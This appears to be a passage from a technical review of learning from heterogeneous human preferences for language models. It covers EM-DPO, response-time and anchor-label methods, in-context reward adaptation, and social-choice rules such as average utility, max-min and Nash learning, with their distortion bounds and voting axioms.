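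Chidambaram and colleagues developed EM-DPO to use three-way choices. It alternates between estimating how likely each rater is to belong to each of a fixed number of types and training a separate policy for each type, with the raters weighted by those probabilities. They tested it on phrases from a personality data set, using simulated raters of three types who each made one choice. Two of the types had exactly opposite preferences. The table shows how often the best policy for each type ranked pairs correctly.

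| Method | First opposed type | Second opposed type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with known types and more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, but accuracy remained far below what is possible when the types are known. The third type did slightly worse. A choice among three responses also provides more information than a choice between two, which might explain some of the gain.

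### Response times

Raters tend to decide faster when their preferences are strong, so response times can reveal the strength of a preference, which a single choice does not. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard psychological model of decision-making. Evidence starts at zero and fluctuates randomly while drifting towards the response the rater values more, at a speed equal to the utility gap $v$. The rater chooses A when the evidence reaches $b$, or B when it reaches $-b$. The probability of choosing A is $\sigma(2bv)$, so the choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model with a κ of $2b$.

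If $b$ is 0.5, raters who prefer A by 1 take 0.23 units of time on average, and those who prefer B by 5 take 0.10. In the second population, where everyone is nearly indifferent, the average is 0.25. The times therefore distinguish the two populations even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice.

Echenique and colleagues estimate the average gap as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,w_b(t_i),$$

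where $z_i$ is 1 if rater $i$ chose A and −1 if they chose B, and $w_b(t_i)$ is a weight that depends on the response time. They proved that this estimate is right on average for any mix of preferences. If $b$ is unknown, they estimate it from the same times, relying mainly on the fastest responses, and the result still converges to the true average as the data grow. They extend the method to many different pairs by assuming, like Chidambaram and colleagues, that utility is a weighted sum of known features.

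One test of using response times to estimate preferences drew on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The target was the average of preferences fitted separately to each person. From 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate with response times pointed about 3.6 degrees away from the target, compared with about 6.5 degrees for the Bradley–Terry estimate. The improvement was small, and the choices had only two features, the amount and the delay.

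The weights make the method sensitive to careless answers. With $b$ at 0.5, a choice made in 0.05 units of time counts about 26 times as much as one made in 0.25, so a rater who clicks without reading looks like someone with a very strong preference. The method also assumes that all raters have the same boundary, meaning they are equally cautious. Echenique and colleagues show that if boundaries differ, their estimate of $b$ converges to the lowest one, so the least cautious raters determine the weights for everyone.

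Reading time is another difficulty for language models. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a constant delay before the decision begins, but not for one that varies randomly between raters. They suggest handling longer responses by adding a feature to the utility gap, but in their model that feature would also change which response the rater prefers. Standard preference data sets don't record response times, so there is no evidence from text yet to settle how much this matters.

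### Labels against a fixed standard

Raters can also judge a response against a fixed standard instead of against another response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* gives each response two such labels, which record whether its utility exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. These thresholds are the anchors. The paper assumes that the utility of each response follows a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. If a share $q_1$ of judgments put the response above the low threshold and $q_2$ above the high one, then

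$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With thresholds of 0 and 1, a response that passes them 84% and 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

If the distribution comes from differences between raters, $r$ is the average utility. The formula can go badly wrong when raters form two camps. Suppose that in the first population everyone gives B a utility of 0, so A is worth 1 to 70% of raters and −5 to the rest. With thresholds of −1 and 0.5, the same 70% put A above both, and the formula divides by zero. If small errors change the shares to 71% above −1 and 69% above 0.5, the formula gives A a mean of about 13, when the true average is −0.8. The formula also requires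 raters to apply the same thresholds, since a strict rater and a lenient one can value a response equally but label it differently.

The experiments used preference data with several judgments per pair, but the anchor labels came from a reward model or an AI judge. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on one of these data sets, MultiPref, the labels raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. With a smaller model, half the labels worked nearly as well as all of them. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, one version with AI-judge labels scored 58.2%, below the 59.3% of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. These results show that quality labels from another model can improve a reward model. They don't test whether the method recovers the average utility of the people who made the comparisons, because a single AI score for each response doesn't capture how those people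 differ.

### Learning one person's reward from a few examples

To serve individual users, a developer needs each person's reward, but training a new model for every user would be expensive. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a single transformer that takes some of a new person's comparisons as input and predicts that person's next choice without further training. They too assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features.

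Their model averages the differences in features between the chosen and rejected responses, then applies a fixed linear map learned from earlier people. They proved that in some populations, the model's estimates for some people remain wrong no matter how many examples it receives. Suppose there is one feature, and the two responses always differ in it by 1. For a person who gives the feature a weight of $\theta$, the average approaches $\tanh(\theta/2)$ as examples accumulate. This limit is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.99 for a weight of 5. A map that is right for the first person multiplies the average by 2.16, which gives the second person a weight of only 2.1. The model then predicts that the second person will choose the response with more of the feature 89% of the time, but they actually choose it 99% of the time.

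Sun and colleagues prove this only for a one-layer transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention, though they present it as a fundamental limit of binary choices. In the example, inverting the tanh function recovers the weight of 5 from the choices. Chidambaram and colleagues show more generally that one person's choice probabilities on enough varied pairs determine all of that person's weights.

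Sun and colleagues address the problem by adding response times to the examples, and they report substantial improvements on simulated data and on records of human decisions. Their method is subject to the drift-diffusion model's problems with hasty answers and reading time, and it still needs varied examples. It requires at least as many pairs as features, and a language model can have thousands of features. Ten comparisons would leave most of a new person's weights undetermined, and the model would have to fill them in from earlier people's data.

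## Which collective objective training should aim at

When raters want different things, they have no single intended objective until someone picks a rule for combining their preferences. Even a developer who knew every rater's utilities exactly would need such a rule to decide what one shared model should do. The choice of rule can matter as much as the quality of the data.

### Four rules, four answers

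For a given prompt, let $u_g(y)$ be the utility of response $y$ to group $g$, let $w_g$ be the group's share of the population, and let $P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$ be the probability that a random rater prefers a response from policy $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. Leaving out the KL penalty, the main candidates are:

- Average utility: maximise $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\sum_g w_g u_g(y)\big]$.
- Max-min: maximise $\min_g \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u_g(y)]$, the utility of the worst-off group.
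- Borda count: maximise $P(\pi \text{ beats } \mu)$, where μ is the distribution that supplied the responses in the comparison data.
- Maximal lottery: maximise $\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$, the win rate against the strongest opponent.

The table applies them to three groups of raters who always choose the response they value more. The four responses appear equally often in the data.

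| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to the first group (55%) | 0 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Utility to the second group (15%) | 1 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Utility to the third group (30%) | 22 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Average utility | 6.75 | 5.20 | 4.40 | 6.00 |
| Utility to the worst-off group | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Average win rate against the others | 35.0% | 61.7% | 55.0% | 48.3% |
| Lowest win rate against any other | 30% | 45% | 55% | 30% |

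Average utility selects A, because the third group values it so highly. Max-min selects D, and no mixture of responses would give the worst-off group more than 6. B has the highest Borda count. The maximal lottery always gives C, which 55% of raters prefer to each alternative. However, C is worth nothing to the other raters and has the lowest average utility.

### Nash learning

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues train a policy to approximate the maximal lottery, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn analysed in 1984. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses together and predicts how often people prefer the first. The policy plays a game against an opponent, and each player tries to produce the response that the preference model predicts people will prefer. At the Nash equilibrium, no opponent beats the policy more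 than half the time. In practice, training also applies a KL penalty to both players, which makes the equilibrium unique, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains.

When preferences form a cycle, the maximal lottery mixes responses. Munos and colleagues imagine three types of rater, each with a firm preference on only one pair of responses. Suppose 30% always prefer B to A, 35% A to C, and 35% C to B, and everyone chooses at random on the other pairs. The lottery gives A and B 35% of the time each and C 30%. A has a slightly higher Borda count than the others, so reward modelling with almost no KL penalty gives only A. If the first type grew to just over a third of the raters and the other two stayed equal, reward modelling would switch entirely to B, while the lottery would barely change.

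The lottery is also less sensitive to which responses the developer generates. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that language models often write the same answer in many slightly different ways, and the Borda count treats each version as a separate alternative. If the data in the four-response example contained six versions of C instead of one, and raters were indifferent between them, C's average win rate would be 51.9% and B's 51.3%, so C would overtake B. The maximal lottery would choose some version of C in both cases.

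### How much average utility a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures each method against average utility. In its model, every user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the same κ for everyone. The developer collects comparisons from an unlimited number of users and may train any policy within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the method's policy. A distortion of 1 would mean the method always finds the best permitted policy.

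Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose κ is 5 and 19.9% of users value A at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining users value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A, and the majority chooses the alternative 62% of the time, so A wins half its comparisons. The other responses also split evenly among themselves. With one comparison per user, the data contain no clue about which response is A, so a method facing many responses can do little better than pick one at random. It would get an average utility of about 0.08, when A would give 0.199, or 2.5 times as much. As the majority's 0.1 shrinks towards zero, and the minority shrinks to keep every pair even, the ratio approaches

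$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is 2.53 when κ is 5. No method can guarantee less distortion than this from single comparisons. If users make several comparisons each, a method might exploit the links between one person's answers, but the bound still holds for reward modelling, DPO and Nash learning.

Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. The table also shows the range that Gölz and colleagues' formulas give, without a KL limit, for reward modelling and DPO, which are equivalent in their model.

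| κ | How often a user picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Nash learning | Reward modelling and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

The proof for Nash learning is short. Let $U$ be average utility and let $\ell=(\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12)/\kappa$. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, two straight lines bound the curve σ over the relevant range, and averaging over users gives

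$$P(\pi\text{ beats }\pi')-\tfrac12\;\le\;\kappa\big(\tfrac14\,U(\pi)-\ell\,U(\pi')\big).$$

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. When $\pi'$ is that highest-utility policy, the left side is at least zero, so its average utility is at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the Nash policy's, which is the bound above. The argument works for any KL limit, because the same limit applies to the Nash policy and its opponents.

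Reward modelling has no such protection. Suppose κ is 5, and 97% of users value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. C makes up 99% of the responses in the comparison data, and A and B share the remainder equally. B beats C 3.6% of the time and A beats C 3.2%, so the fitted reward ranks B above A, although A beats B 71% of the time. Without a KL limit this mistake does no harm, because the policy would give C. But suppose the reference policy gives A and B half the time each, and C too rarely for the policy to move to it within the limit. A limit of log 2, or 0.69, still lets the policy move all its probability to A or to B. Reward modelling chooses B, which has an average utility of 0.03, while Nash learning chooses A, which has an average utility of 0.194.

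This gap can grow exponentially with κ. In a similar example with a κ of 10, one user in 5,000 is enough to make reward modelling choose a response worth 1/500 as much as the best one. If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently, the distortion has no limit at any κ. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, which could affect its rankings in this way.

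### What the worst case leaves out

The exponential result requires comparison data very different from the reference policy's outputs. Developers often sample the responses being compared from the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward modelling can be in that case. They suggest a κ of about 4.6 is plausible, since a user would then choose a worthless response over an ideal one 1% of the time. At that value, Nash learning's distortion would be at most 2.34.

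Nash learning has a better guarantee, but it isn't better for every population. In the four-response example, it chose the response with the lowest average utility. In the earlier examples of disagreement, it would choose the medium-length summary and the response that a tenth of raters find offensive, as the Borda count does.

Nash learning and reward-based training may seldom differ much in practice. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, proved that the two reach nearly the same policy when a difference between two scores almost explains every pairwise preference. Xing found that single scores fit the Chatbot Arena votes closely. Koriyama and Liang also question whether a developer should prepare for the strongest possible opponent, and call Nash learning "intrinsically more pessimistic" than reward-based training. But even when the two methods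 agree, both can be far from the best average utility. In the population where A was worth 2.5 times as much as anything else, one reward fits every choice perfectly, and neither method can find A.

The ratio also depends on where the zero point of utility is set. Adding 1 to every utility in that example would change no one's choices but would reduce the ratio from 2.5 to 1.1.

### Average utility or the worst-off group

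Shirali and colleagues argue that average utility is the natural target. They consider rules that score each response from the utilities that different types of rater assign to it. A developer can learn these utilities only from choices, so a rule should rank responses the same way for all utilities that fit those choices. They proved that, under weak conditions, a rule does this only if it is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the types' utilities plus a constant. Weighting each person equally gives average utility, and they say that any other weighting needs a strong justification.

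The proof rules out max-min because each group's choices determine its utilities only up to an added constant. If the third group in the four-response example valued every response 10 points more, its members would make the same choices, and average utility would still select A. But the first two groups would be the worst off, so max-min would switch from D to B. The same problem affects Nash social welfare, which multiplies the groups' utilities and, despite its name, has no direct connection with Nash learning.

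The argument for average utility also has a gap, because it assumes that all groups have the same κ, as averaging separate reward models does.

The case for max-min is that training on a single reward can neglect a minority's preferences. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound on how far single-reward training falls short of what a group wants. The bound rises as the group gets smaller or its preferences become more distinctive. In their experiment on film reviews, the majority preferred positive text and the minority preferred short text. A model trained on a single reward produced very positive text but did not reflect the preference for brevity. Their alternative sorts raters into groups, fits a reward for each and trains the policy to maximise the lowest of the groups' penalised rewards.

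Max-min does not always favour the minority with the most at stake. In the college-advice example, if a response that omits the Pell Grant is worth 0 to everyone, max-min chooses it, because mentioning the grant would leave the richer students slightly below 0, however much it helped the poorer ones. Max-min would mention the grant if the poorer students were much worse off to begin with, but comparisons between responses don't show who is worse off.

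One way to remove the undetermined constants is to measure each group's gain over the reference policy. If the reference policy in the four-response example gives each response equally often, the policy that maximizes the smallest gain gives D 91% of the time and A 9%, and every group gains at least 0.2. The theorem doesn't cover this rule, or the Borda count, because both judge a response partly by the utilities of other responses. But any group can block a change that leaves it worse off, so mentions of the grant would stay as rare as they were before training.

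A weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids that veto. *MPO* (2025) describes this as the other common approach to diverse preferences. The developer could give low-income students extra weight and still have a well-defined target, but would have to defend the weights openly.

### Voting axioms that Bradley–Terry fitting violates

Another approach is to list properties that any acceptable rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward modelling against two such axioms. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward class can produce that ranking, then the fitted reward gives it.

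A Bradley–Terry reward that can give each response any score satisfies the first axiom but can violate the second. In the four-response example, the majorities rank the responses C, B, D, A, but the fitted reward puts B first. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, it can violate both axioms, even when every rater submits a complete ranking that such a reward could reproduce. Ge and colleagues proved this for a wide class of convex losses, including Bradley–Terry.

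Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how training can overrule a unanimous preference, using an example with a single rater and a limit on the size of the weights. Suppose the rater gives the first feature a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 1. Response A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.01, 0.01), so their utilities are 0.2, 0 and 0.008, and the rater prefers C to B. If the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, training puts almost all the weight on the first feature, because that feature separates A from B and C by a wide margin. C then gets a reward of about −0.01, which is below B's reward of 0. With several raters, no explicit limit is necessary, because their disagreement already penalises large weights.

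Hollender and Kraiczy proved that more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded weights, can fail in the same way. Linear rewards do satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and the paired responses are always equally far apart, but they can still violate majority consistency. Because large groups of raters are seldom unanimous, Hollender and Kraiczy apply the result mainly to written principles, treating each principle as a voter. A response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could then receive the higher reward.

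Ge and colleagues designed a linear rule, based on Copeland's rule, that satisfies both axioms. Their rule assumes that each rater's ranking fits some linear reward. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption and look for a linear reward with few violations. On a data set that identifies each annotator, their method had 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry reward. Neither result shows how often a full-sized reward model, which learns its own features, violates the axioms.

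### Objections to a collective objective

One objection is that utilities aren't comparable between people. If no fact settles whether one person's mild annoyance matters more than another's benefit, average utility and distortion have no clear meaning. The maximal lottery, like the Borda count, avoids such comparisons. A developer could defend Nash learning by arguing that no other policy would win a majority against it. But counting each choice equally is also a decision about how much people's concerns should matter.

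A second objection is that the raters may not represent the users. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model has to generalise from its sample of annotators to a much wider population. In the four-response example, suppose the first group makes up 55% of raters but only 45% of users, and the second group makes up the difference. The maximal lottery is C for the raters but B for the users. A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can correct the proportions by reweighting their choices. But reweighting can't supply the views of a group with no raters, and it assumes that each group's raters are typical of it.

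In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to preferences as the target because people construct them from values and reasons that a single number cannot capture, and because preferences change with context and over time. Raters comparing responses usually judge how well each one does a particular job, such as following instructions, and not what would be best for them overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as that of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a model trained on a fixed data set continues to reflect old judgments as its users change.

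Much of this critique is compatible with preference training. Developers can collect new comparisons as standards change, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. Their account of what raters judge also fits the idea of an intended objective, which is a standard for responses and need not be a personal desire. But a negotiated standard would still require a rule for settling disagreements. People who agree that an assistant should be honest and tactful can still disagree about which of two answers to a grieving user is better, and a single model has to give that user an answer.
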